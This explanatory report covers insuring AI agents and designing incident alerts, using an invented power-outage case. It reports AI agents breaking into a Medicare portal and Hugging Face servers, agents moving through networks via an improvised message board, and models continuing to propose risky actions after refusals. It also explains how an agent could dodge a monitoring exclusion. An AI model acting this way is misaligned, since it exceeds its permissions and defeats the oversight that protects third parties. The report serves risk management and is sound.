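The invented contract mentions AI models, but many real ones don't, and whether those cover an agent's mistakes is a matter of interpretation. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls this "silent AI": AI-related risks that a contract does not explicitly cover or exclude. The term follows "silent cyber", which insurers used about a decade ago for a similar problem with computer attacks.

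Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that a study by Trout and colleagues found that conventional contracts may account for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The study's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, and Rosanes notes that some people in the industry question the warnings for that reason. The exact share is hard to verify, but Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association described the same problem at a conference in June 2026. He said that common clauses in cyber contracts could cover AI risks unintentionally and that explicit cover was still hard to find (Insurance Times, 2026).

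An insurance contract that doesn't mention AI may well cover a loss caused by an AI agent. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform that fails and disrupts a supply chain, and suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover the lost business. But the contract's existing conditions for coverage still apply. Many property contracts require physical damage, and opening a switch does not damage it. Many cyber contracts require a security failure, but Zhu's *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a large loss through flawed reasoning or an unauthorised action without anyone breaking into a network.

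Whether such a cyber contract covers the Monday night outage could depend on who wrote the false maintenance note. If an intruder planted it, the company could argue that a security failure caused the outage. If a planner mistakenly typed the wrong line number, there was no security failure, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases. To settle this, the company needs the record of who wrote to the agent's memory.

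### The exclusions of January 2026

Insurers that don't want to cover AI by accident can exclude it. In the United States, many use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business is liable for injuring other people or damaging their property. Verisk said the exclusions were meant to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

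Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. It defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code. A companion form, CG 40 48 (*Exclusion*, 2025), removes cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes harms such as defamation, on the same basis. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* summarises the broadest form, CG 40 47.

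| Form | Cover it changes | What the insurer no longer pays for if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms concern claims by other people, so they would not affect the electricity company's claim for its own 1.9 million euros, but they would matter if a customer fell on a dark staircase during the outage and sued. An agent built on a language model fits the definition, because the model was trained on data and creates text, and a switching command is arguably a "response". The dispute would then be over the phrase "arising out of". Gallagher warns that the broad wording may apply even when AI is only one of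 several contributing factors. On that reading, the insurer could refuse the claim even though a person wrote the false note and the staircase had no emergency light. CG 35 08 is more likely to concern the software company, which sells the agent as a product.

Trout and colleagues criticize the definition for grouping a chatbot that returns text and waits for the next question with an agent that carries out a long plan, although their risks are very different. That may be acceptable to an insurer that wants to exclude both, but it makes the definition less useful for writing cover, since a company may want to insure only one of them.

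Some exclusions go much further. Hopkins, a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, showed an "absolute exclusion" to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so a supplier's use could be enough. It also excludes claims arising from inadequate procedures or training relating to AI. If the electricity company's shareholders sued its directors over the outage, the directors might argue that the fault was poor management and not the agent, but this wording also excludes poor management of AI.

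Insurers seem to be adopting AI exclusions quickly. Several large US insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own forms in addition to the standard ones, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80 percent of such filings so far. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to using them, and that most insurers worldwide draw on Verisk's wording expertise. A European company should therefore check its renewal documents for similar language. A checker should store the contract with its endorsements (the documents that amend it) and their dates, because a one-page endorsement can reverse the main text's result.

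### Dedicated AI cover, AIUC-1 and double triggers

Exclusions create demand for insurance that covers AI explicitly. Zhu describes three approaches in the market: stretching existing contracts, adding endorsements that spell out which AI risks they cover, and selling separate AI contracts. Trout and colleagues say separate contracts have limits of at most $50 million, and that the largest deployments will need ten or a hundred times as much. They also describe these contracts as expensive, scarce and often narrow. The invented company's 5 million euro limit is well below that maximum, so the hard part would be finding a contract that covers switching errors.

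Insurers want evidence about the agent before they sell such cover, and certification is one source. AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Trout and colleagues compare it with broader frameworks and report that it covers security, safety and reliability in business use, prescribes detailed technical controls, and requires an agent to meet benchmarks in standardised tests every quarter. The other frameworks in the comparison require or recommend reliability testing but set no benchmarks. AIUC-1 doesn't include controls for the companies that supply the underlying model or the cloud service.

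AIUC writes the standard, certifies agents against it and insures them, so it has a stake in the results at several points. This could make it lenient, because the companies it certifies are its customers, or strict, because it loses money on insurance when certified agents fail. There isn't enough claims data yet to show which effect is stronger. A certificate is also limited evidence of how an agent behaved on a particular night. If the software company changed the scaffolding on the Friday before the outage, the last quarterly test examined a different version. A contract checker can verify that the certificate was valid on the Monday and which version it named, but it can't infer from the certificate that the agent behaved properly.

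Some contracts use a double trigger, under which the insurer pays only if two things have happened, such as a financial loss and a measured fall in the AI system's performance below an agreed level. This protects the insurer from paying for ordinary business losses that have little to do with the AI, but it leaves a gap in cover for rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose the electricity company's contract required a loss above the deductible and more than two wrong switching commands per thousand over the previous 30 days. If the agent had sent 2,000 commands in that time and three were wrong, the rate would be 1.5 per thousand, and the company would receive nothing for the 1.9 million euros. A buyer should test a contract like this against a single bad event before signing it.

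Exclusions for failures of the underlying model, such as the one in the invented contract, address a different risk, which is that one defect could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude such failures for now, but concede that without proper logs and controls it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's bad configuration. In the Monday case, the company can point to the false note and the missing check. The insurer can reply that a better model would have compared the note with the live network readings. The replayed decisions implicated the note, which supports the company, but the model may have been at fault too.

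### Writing the contract as a program

Since much of the check follows fixed steps, researchers have tried to turn whole contracts into programs that answer coverage questions, mostly for health insurance. *Equitable Access to Justice* (Kant, Kant and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified hospital-cash contract of about two pages. Its exclusions include injuries from skydiving and police service. The contract also requires a medical check-up within six months of the start date, with written confirmation within seven months.

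The check-up condition is hard to encode because the program needs a "not yet due" state as well as "met" and "broken". A patient who goes to hospital in month three without having had the check-up is still covered, because the deadline hasn't passed. A condition that the electricity company keep its logs for six months needs the same state if the company makes a claim in month one. The older model, GPT-4o, missed this state. Over ten attempts, its programs answered an average of 2.4 of nine test questions correctly, compared with 7.5 for those of o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering.

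In a larger study, *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on the same contract. They asked seven models the nine questions directly, had the same seven write the contract unaided as a program in the logic language Prolog, and had four models write it using an expert's list of the facts that every claim would contain.

| Method | Result on the simple contract |
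|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | Five models scored 78 percent in every trial; the best averaged 88 |
| Model writes the program unaided | 41 to 89 percent; six of the seven models did worse than when asked directly |
| Model writes the program with a list of facts | Three models scored 100 percent; DeepSeek-R1 scored 73 |

When asked directly, most models wrongly refused the claim of a police officer whose son bit him on the ankle while he was off duty. They applied the exclusion for police service, although the injury had nothing to do with the job. An insurer could make the same mistake with an AI exclusion by refusing every claim from a company that uses an agent. In the unaided programs, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so the program would refuse a claim only if the patient was, for example, both a firefighter and over 80.

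The help mattered less on longer texts. Kant and colleagues tested two infertility coverages from a real student health plan. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 95 and 87 percent, and the other three scored between 37 and 72 percent. In one coverage, some rules change at age 39 and others at 40. A program by GPT-4o left out the rule that starts at 39. *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance* (2024) also found that a model's code was mostly sound for a scenario with three conditions, but in a more complex scenario it left out the required link between a fracture and osteoporosis.

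These studies are small and used old models, and none of them covers business interruption or AI liability. Current models would probably score higher. The lesson about the list of facts seems likely to hold for newer models too, because it concerns the claim and not the model. Before anyone encodes the electricity company's contract, someone who understands claims should list the facts it depends on, such as when the outage began, which customers lost power, what caused it and which endorsements were in force. Someone should then test the program on invented claims with known answers, including awkward ones like the off-duty officer.

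### What software can test and what people must decide

Even a perfect translation can't establish a missing fact or settle a meaning that the parties dispute. Kant, Kant and colleagues distinguish the fairly deterministic parts of law, such as written rules and precedents, from those that aren't, such as judicial interpretation and fairness. Most parts of an insurance contract contain both.

| Part | Software can test | A person must decide |
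|---|---|---|
| Insured party | Whether the company's name is on the contract | Whether a contractor running the control room counts |
| Covered event | Whether customers lost power without a plan, and when | Whether a permitted but unwise command was an "error" |
| Period | Whether the recorded start falls between two dates | When an event began, if the false note was months old |
| Exclusions | Whether the agent uses a model that fits the AI definition | Whether the loss "arose out of" AI |
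| Conditions | Whether the company paid the premium and kept the logs | Whether its precautions were reasonable |
| Amount | The deductible, the retained share, the limit and what earlier claims have used up | Which costs belong to the loss, and whether it was one event or several |

The person is usually a claims adjuster, who investigates and values losses, normally for the insurer. An adjuster can decide whether overtime for repair crews belongs in the 1.9 million euros. If the company and the insurer can't agree what "arising out of" means, a court or an arbitrator decides. That decision makes the phrase's meaning more predictable for later claims, at least in that jurisdiction. AI exclusions are new, so few such decisions can exist yet.

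A contract checker should return one of three answers: the tests pass, a test clearly fails, or a person must decide. When a fact is missing, the safe response for a checker that controls switching commands is to block the command. A contract checker should instead refer the case to a person who can look for the fact. If it treated the missing fact as "no cover", the company might never contact its insurer about a loss that the insurer would have paid. The company should treat even "a test clearly fails" as its own opinion, which the insurer or a court may not share.

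Good records can also help the insurer. An insurer invoking an AI exclusion would rely on the same trace that proves the agent opened switch 27. The company still needs good records for repairs, for regulators and often to meet the contract's own conditions, but this risk gives it a reason to read the exclusions before buying the contract.

### Estimating the cost before a claim

To set a premium, an insurer also has to estimate losses that haven't happened. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose doing this from the agent's trace. They argue that a price per AI product makes little sense, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very costly in a financial one. Their unit is an episode, meaning one customer's task and the trace the agent produced while doing it.

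The method has three layers of fixed rules and does not ask a language model to judge anything. Software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as read, write, delete or financial. It then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the run it comes and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. Irreversibility multiplies the combined score of the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The trace's overall score mixes the average action score with the average of the worst ones. Finally, the rules combine this score with the customer's assets and the contract's terms:

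```
L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Expected claim: what the insurer expects to pay, on average, per episode | To be calculated |
| p | Probability that the episode leads to a claim | 0.02 |
| v | Average attribution score of the trace's actions, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| ρ (rho) | Share of the loss above the deductible that the policyholder keeps | 0.10 |
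| S | Severity: the size of the loss if there is one | 1.9 million euros |
| D | Deductible | 250,000 euros |
| C | Limit | 5 million euros |
| E[ ] | Average over the possible values of S | Not needed, because S has one value here |

With these values, the part of the formula after the probabilities is 0.9 × 1,650,000 = 1,485,000 euros, the same as the payment for the Monday outage. The insurer owes this amount once it has accepted a claim. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,485,000 = 23,760 euros, which is what the insurer should expect to pay before anyone knows whether there will be a claim. An adjuster who multiplied the 1,485,000 euros by v because attribution is only 80 percent certain would be misusing the formula.

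The premium depends on how an episode is defined. If 0.02 is the probability of a claim over a year of switching work, 23,760 euros is a plausible starting point for the annual premium. If it is the probability for one night's maintenance plan, the company should expect about seven claims a year, costing its insurer around 8.7 million euros, and the agent should not be doing switching work at all.

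The average E also needs care, because S usually varies between incidents. Suppose four incidents in five cost 100,000 euros and the fifth costs 9.1 million. The average loss is still 1.9 million euros, but the insurer pays nothing for the small incidents and only up to its limit for the large one. The average of the bracketed part is now 1 million euros instead of 1.65 million, and the expected claim falls to 14,400 euros. The insurer pays less and the company pays more, because the company bears everything above the limit.

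A premium equal to the expected claim would not cover the insurer's claims in a bad year, so Xu and colleagues add a charge based on the average claim in the worst 5 percent of cases. For a customer with a 2 percent chance of a claim, that average is 475,200 euros with the values above. Charging 30 percent of it would add 142,560 euros, six times the expected claim. In their simulations, these charges raised the insurer's chance of covering its claims and costs, from 4.5 to 79.8 percent at the highest charge, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

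### How far the tests go

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. Pricing by product alone missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, and pricing by trace reduced the average error to $569. Product pricing also made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, which benefited customers with risky financial tasks.

Part of the improvement is to be expected, because the researchers simulated the losses using their own rules about customers and traces, and a method that uses the same information should predict those losses well. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the amounts. The researchers took their loss sizes from 31 public cases, since no insurer has published a history of settled claims for AI agents. They acknowledge that their results can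 be used to compare pricing methods but not as actual rates.

Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real traces from agents that write software, with assigned customer profiles and dollar values. On 5,000 such traces, the score's ability to rank risky runs above safe ones was 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on the sequences of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or adjuster can see why it is high, which is a fair reason because insurers have to justify their decisions. The score is still a weak predictor, and nobody has tested it on agents that control physical equipment.

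Better prices did not reduce the worst losses in these tests, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. The losses fell when the method also triggered a review before risky actions. On the software traces, this reduced the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. It matched a panel of AI reviewers while sending 18.8 percent of episodes for review, compared with the panel's 51.3 percent. The method triggered a review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. For the electricity company, thirty seconds of an engineer's time might cost 50 cents. At that price, reviewing every switching command would pay for itself if it prevented one outage with a claim of 1.485 million euros in about three million commands, or in 113 years at the agent's maximum of 72 a day.

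### Charging for each action

Another proposal, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), would price each risky action before the agent carries it out. Software calculates a charge, called a toll, that reflects how much riskier the action is than a safe alternative that the contract fixes in advance. Each toll uses up part of a reserve budget. If the remaining budget covers the toll, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software substitutes the safe alternative or asks a person.

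Chen sorts actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding data and small payments have no toll. For the other four classes, the safe alternatives are to preview a change to data, log a proposed deletion, draft a large payment for approval, and refer to a person any commitment to an outside party. A switching command doesn't fit neatly into any class. It could count as a reversible change because the agent can close the switch again, but that would not undo a three-hour outage for 14,000 customers. The contract would have to assign switching commands to a class explicitly.

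Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget for a night is 100,000 euros and an ordinary switching command has a toll of 30,000. The agent could send three ordinary commands, and the fourth would go to an engineer, as under Rule 2. A command on a line with thousands of customers might have a toll of 90,000, so the agent could send only one. This would be a more sensible limit than a simple count of commands, provided the tolls are right.

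Chen tried the scheme in four settings, including a database and customer-service records from τ-bench. The reserve needed to let agents carry out half of their risky actions varied 22-fold across these settings. In a live test with three models, a low budget prevented any actual losses, but the models differed in how often they kept proposing risky actions after a refusal. Insurers might therefore charge different amounts for different models doing the same job.

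### How a policyholder could game the price

If a company pays for insurance by the action, it has a reason to make its actions look cheaper to insure. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) lists five ways to do this and proposes a contract term to counter each.

| What the policyholder does | Contract term that prevents it |
|---|---|
| Splits a risky action into small ones | Charge on the running total, so that splitting saves nothing |
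| Chooses the safe alternative after seeing the toll | Fix the alternatives when the contract starts |
| Spreads actions over several agents, sessions or subsidiaries | Add up everything under common control |
| Uses an agent whose requests often fail before the software can price them | Send failures to a person and charge a fee |
| Names a reliable model in the contract and runs a worse one | Offer terms by model, with penalties that make honesty the best choice |

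Agents can lower their total toll by splitting exposure among themselves if the toll rises faster than the risk. Suppose the toll is the square of the exposure. One agent with 4 units of exposure would pay 16, while two agents with 2 units each would pay 4 apiece, or 8 in total, although the network bears the same risk. Charging the toll on their combined exposure brings the total back to 16.

An unreliable agent can appear safe because it executes few actions, so failed requests can be a way to cheat. In one of Chen's tests, about 36 percent of the requests from the model Kimi K2.5 were invalid, far more than for any other model. If there is no fee for a failed request, the policyholder benefits whenever the toll it avoids is greater than the value of the action plus the cost of the failure. With a toll of 50 euros, a value of 20 and a failure cost of 10, each failure saves 20 euros, so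 a fee of at least 20 euros per failed request removes the incentive.

Chen's proofs assume that the insurer can see which agents and companies are under common control, which may be difficult with a chain of contractors. He also stresses that a contract nobody can game may still cover an unsafe agent. A misreported model is hard for the insurer to detect, because the trace that names the model comes from the policyholder's own software. An independent record would have to come from the firm that runs the model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model providers to get usage data directly, much as some car insurers collect driving data from the vehicle.

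## Deciding what raises an alert and who receives it

The electricity company can't notify its insurer until someone inside the company knows what has happened. If the company sends its staff too few alerts, or so many that they stop reading them, it may first learn about an outage from its customers.

### Events that can raise an alert

| Event | Example from the invented company | Who needs it first |
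|---|---|---|
| A check blocks an action | The checker stops a fourth switching command | Engineer on duty |
| An action or outcome breaks a rule | The fourth command goes through and 14,000 customers lose power | Engineer on duty |
| The agent behaves abnormally | It sends the same failing request 50 times | Team that runs the agent |
| Someone outside complains | A water company reports that its pumps have stopped | Control room |
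| Someone records an attribution event | At 02:45 the engineer writes that the command probably caused the outage | Legal and insurance staff |
| Someone revises an attribution event | Thursday's version gives a false note as the probable cause | Everyone who received the earlier version |

Abnormal behaviour belongs on the list because many failures don't show in an agent's final output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and reasoning that departs from the expected pattern. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) criticises the common practice of alerting when mean accuracy crosses a threshold, because the mean can look good while serious failures occur. If the invented agent goes from breaking a rule in 2 of its 20,000 daily actions to breaking one in 4, its compliance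 rate falls only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent, and nobody would set a threshold fine enough to catch the difference.

Incident reports are useful only if somebody reads them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach in September. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on official emails, the report reached a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on a Thursday. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began work on the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The minister responsible admitted that the inbox also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Yet an OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary inquiry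 that the agency might never have discovered the breach without that email.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations give third parties a way to report possible incidents and take the reports seriously, including claims that one of the organisation's own systems is attacking someone else's. An organisation that runs agents should expect such claims. The electricity company could put a form on its website that asks for the time and the affected system, so staff can match a complaint to the agent's trace in a few minutes.

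### Alerting before anyone knows the cause

If the company held the first alert until someone had judged the agent the probable cause, it would go out at 02:45 instead of 02:11. The agent takes about 470 actions in those 34 minutes. If the early alert turns out to be wrong, the company has temporarily paused an agent that did not cause the incident, on a night when the engineers were already busy.

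A company can respond to an incident well before anyone establishes who caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

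OpenAI waited for more facts in the Medicare case. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon was talking about telling outsiders, but the case for early alerts inside a company is stronger.

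An attribution event needs a second alert, sent to different people. When the engineer on duty records at 02:45 that the agent probably caused the outage, nothing changes on the network, but a reporting period may have begun. The engineer is working to restore power and has no reason to know that the insurance contract sets a deadline for notice, or that a law might. The people who track those deadlines, here a company lawyer and the insurance manager, need the finding and its stated confidence. They also need to know when the outage began and when staff first learned of it, because different deadlines run from different events. Without the alert, the lawyer might not see the log entry until a week later.

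Thursday's revision should go to the same people, because it attributes the outage partly to the company's own maintenance note, which could change what the company has to tell its insurer. A revision that clears the agent should also go to them, since someone may then have to correct or withdraw a notice.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Some checks rarely raise a false alarm. Rule 2 is a count, so its alerts are correct if the log is correct. Detectors that estimate, such as a model that scores how unusual an action looks, raise false alarms more often. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions is a real violation. The company's detector catches 90 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless actions.

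```
real violations a day  = 20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2
true alerts a day      = 0.90 × 2          = 1.8
false alerts a day     = 0.01 × 19,998     ≈ 200
share that are real    = 1.8 / (1.8 + 200) ≈ 0.9 percent
```

The detector is right about 99 percent of harmless actions, but more than 99 percent of its alerts are false. Harmless actions are so common that the 1 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful actions it catches. Axelsson formalised this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for computer security. Two decades later, the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls it a primary cause of alert fatigue.

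| Violations caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 2.0 | 200 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |

Catching every violation would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms a hundredfold would raise it to almost half. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier what share of harmless actions its detector flags, and be suspicious of "99 percent accurate". The false alarm rate is easy to test. If the detector raises no false alarms on 30,000 harmless actions, a day and a half of the agent's work, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.01 percent.

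False alerts also reduce the number of violations that people find. At five minutes each, 200 alerts take almost 17 hours to review. If the engineers review 50 a day in no particular order, they will see about a quarter of the true ones, so even if the detector catches 90 percent of violations, people will see only about 22 percent of them. In this example, the uninvestigated rate, which the survey defines as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, is about 75 percent.

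The company can also run the detector only on switching commands. Rule 2 allows at most 72 of these a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of them produces less than one false alert a day. It would miss violations in other actions, such as a wrongly edited record, but those are usually easier to undo.

### Alert fatigue in security teams and hospitals

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many false alerts to miss or ignore the true ones. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from a security team that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or between 2 and 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Agents will produce many alerts of that kind, for example when an engineer approves a command by phone and nobody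 records the approval. A better detector can't remove these alerts, because the rule was broken. The company has to change the rule or the way it records approvals.

Hospitals have studied excessive alarms for longer. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites studies in which devices in adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, more than 80 percent of which need no clinical response. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites findings that 86 to 99.5 percent of alarms were false, and research in which nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off.

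*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study with much better figures, in which 70.8 percent of alarms were valid and only 15.3 percent false. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. An alarm for a dip in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds is valid, but the nurse who responds has nothing to do. The electricity company should count how many of its alerts led somebody to act, because a count of valid alerts would make the system look more useful than it is.

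It is unclear how many deaths alarm fatigue causes. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths, but that category is broader than fatigue. Research cited in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* suggests that fatigue rises as the share of false alarms goes from 30 to 70 percent. The best detector in the table above, with 53 percent false alerts, would be near the middle of that range. But four alerts a day are a much smaller burden than 820, so the comparison shouldn't worry the control room much.

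### Grouping and ranking

One event can set off many alerts. On the Monday night, the violation of Rule 2, the unexpected loss of supply and the first customer calls all concern the same lines within a few minutes, so software can combine them into one incident that lists all three.

Security teams use a similar idea called risk-based alerting, which scores an alert partly by what else has happened to the same user or machine. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of it in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They gave an alert a higher score if its rule had a high severity level, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occurred close together on the same machine, if that kind of alert was rare, or if it did not recur at regular intervals. On eight alert datasets, they measured how often each method ranked a true alert above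 a false one. The combined score averaged 0.92 and the severity level alone averaged 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Severity alone also worked far better on some datasets than on others.

The data came from one real company network and four test installations, and it covers attacks on computers, not mistakes by agents. But the method needs no training data and almost no compute, so the electricity company could try it on old traces.

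Uetz and colleagues' method ranks alerts without deleting any, and analysts work down the list until they run out of time. Alerts near the bottom may therefore go unread. A single unapproved command on a hospital line could rank low because nothing else happened near it, so Rule 1 alerts should skip the ranking and go straight to the engineer.

The time window for grouping alerts also matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI had before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use the same board. Software that groups alerts by day would not have connected the two events, and a longer window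 would have helped only if the first team had recorded its observation as an alert. The rules that Uetz and colleagues collected use windows of 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days, and an agent that runs continuously probably needs all three.

### Severity levels

NIST recommends ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, what the incident has disrupted and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them in the order they arrive. Microsoft defines four severity levels for agent incidents. At the top level, where an agent has harmed or is harming people or systems, someone must classify the incident and appoint an incident commander within 15 minutes. Staff then stop the agent, cut its network access, preserve the logs and tell the legal team within an hour.

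That is a reasonable template for office software, but an hour is too long on a power network. The workflow also puts notification fifth, after the fix, which is hard to reconcile with its own one-hour limit for telling lawyers. It cites Article 62 of the EU AI Act for a duty set out in Article 73, so companies should take their legal deadlines from another source.

The invented company might use these levels:

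| Level | Example | How the alert goes out | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100 customers unexpectedly lose power after a switching command; any unapproved command on a hospital line, even a blocked one | Phone call, and software withdraws the agent's switching permission | 5 minutes |
| 2 | A blocked fourth command; a command that appears in only one of the two logs | Control-room screen with a sound | 10 minutes |
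| 3 | Repeated failed requests that change nothing | Ticket | Same working day |
| 4 | A crew record with a missing field | Weekly count | None |

The blocked hospital command is at level 1 because severity should reflect what could have happened. If the company rated incidents by actual harm, this near miss would rank below a missing field in a crew record.

Severity is also a poor guide to who needs to know. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, which may have been fair, since OpenAI had found no sign that its agent had reached patient records. But an AI agent had broken into a government system, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A separate field on the alert could list the people to notify regardless of damage.

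### Reviewing alerts before calling people

A company can run a fast detector on every action and a slower review only on the actions it flags. Suppose the reviewer, a model or a person, passes on 95 percent of the true alerts and dismisses 98 percent of the false ones. The engineer then receives 4 false alerts a day instead of 200, along with 1.7 true ones. About 30 percent of the engineer's alerts are now real, up from under 1 percent, but the share of violations caught falls from 90 to 85.5 percent.

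This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. On the Monday night, a reviewing model that read the same maintenance notes as the agent might have concluded that the lines behind switch 27 had another supply, and dismissed the alert. The reviewer needs evidence the agent didn't rely on, such as live network readings. For agents that write software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a monitor may decide whether a case meets the rule for calling a person, but should not make the decision reserved for that person.

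Staff should check some dismissed alerts to see whether the reviewer was right to dismiss them. Violations the detector missed are harder to find. About one occurs every five days among nearly 20,000 unflagged actions a day, so a random sample of 100 actions a day would include one roughly every three years. The company should sample switching commands much more heavily and then, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, weight the results to match the real mix of actions. If 2 percent of the 72 switching commands a day break a rule, that is about 1.4 violations a day. Without the weighting, applying that 2 percent to all 20,000 actions would give 400.

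### Exclusions that outlive their reason

When a rule produces too many false alerts, staff often add an exclusion that stops it from firing in a certain situation. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique.

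Dhananjeyan and Kumaran think exclusions are usually sensible when somebody adds them, but nobody is responsible for removing them. Many are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of the exclusions that name a file path by choosing a suitable file name. The study covers a shared public collection of rules, and a company might maintain its own better or worse.

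Suppose the electricity company's engineers grow tired of Rule 2 alerts on busy nights and exclude commands that are part of a maintenance plan. The fourth command on the Monday night was part of one, so the exclusion would have silenced its Rule 2 alert. If the agent writes the plan number into its own requests, it can also avoid the alert by adding a number. An exclusion should rely on information the agent can't write, name the person who asked for it, and expire after a few months unless somebody renews it. Before adding one, the company should test it on past incidents to see which alerts disappear.

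### Who receives the alert and what they can do

Every alert at the top two levels needs one named owner, because a message to a group lets each member assume that another will answer. On the Monday night the owner is the engineer on duty. If that engineer hasn't acknowledged the call by 02:16, the software calls a reserve, and at 02:21 it calls the operations manager. In NIST's terms, the call to the manager is elevation, which means involving more senior management, rather than escalation, which generally means adding resources or changing time frames. The company should also make sure the reserve's phone doesn't depend on the lines that have just failed.

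The owner of an alert must be able to act on it. NIST recommends that an organisation's policy state who may disconnect or shut down technology, and notes that senior leaders may keep the decision for critical services. Those leaders will be asleep when an alert arrives at 02:11, so the company has to give the engineer on duty advance written authority to pause the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says an owner needs the power to reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow its scope or let it resume, and argues that naming someone without these powers "assigns accountability without control".

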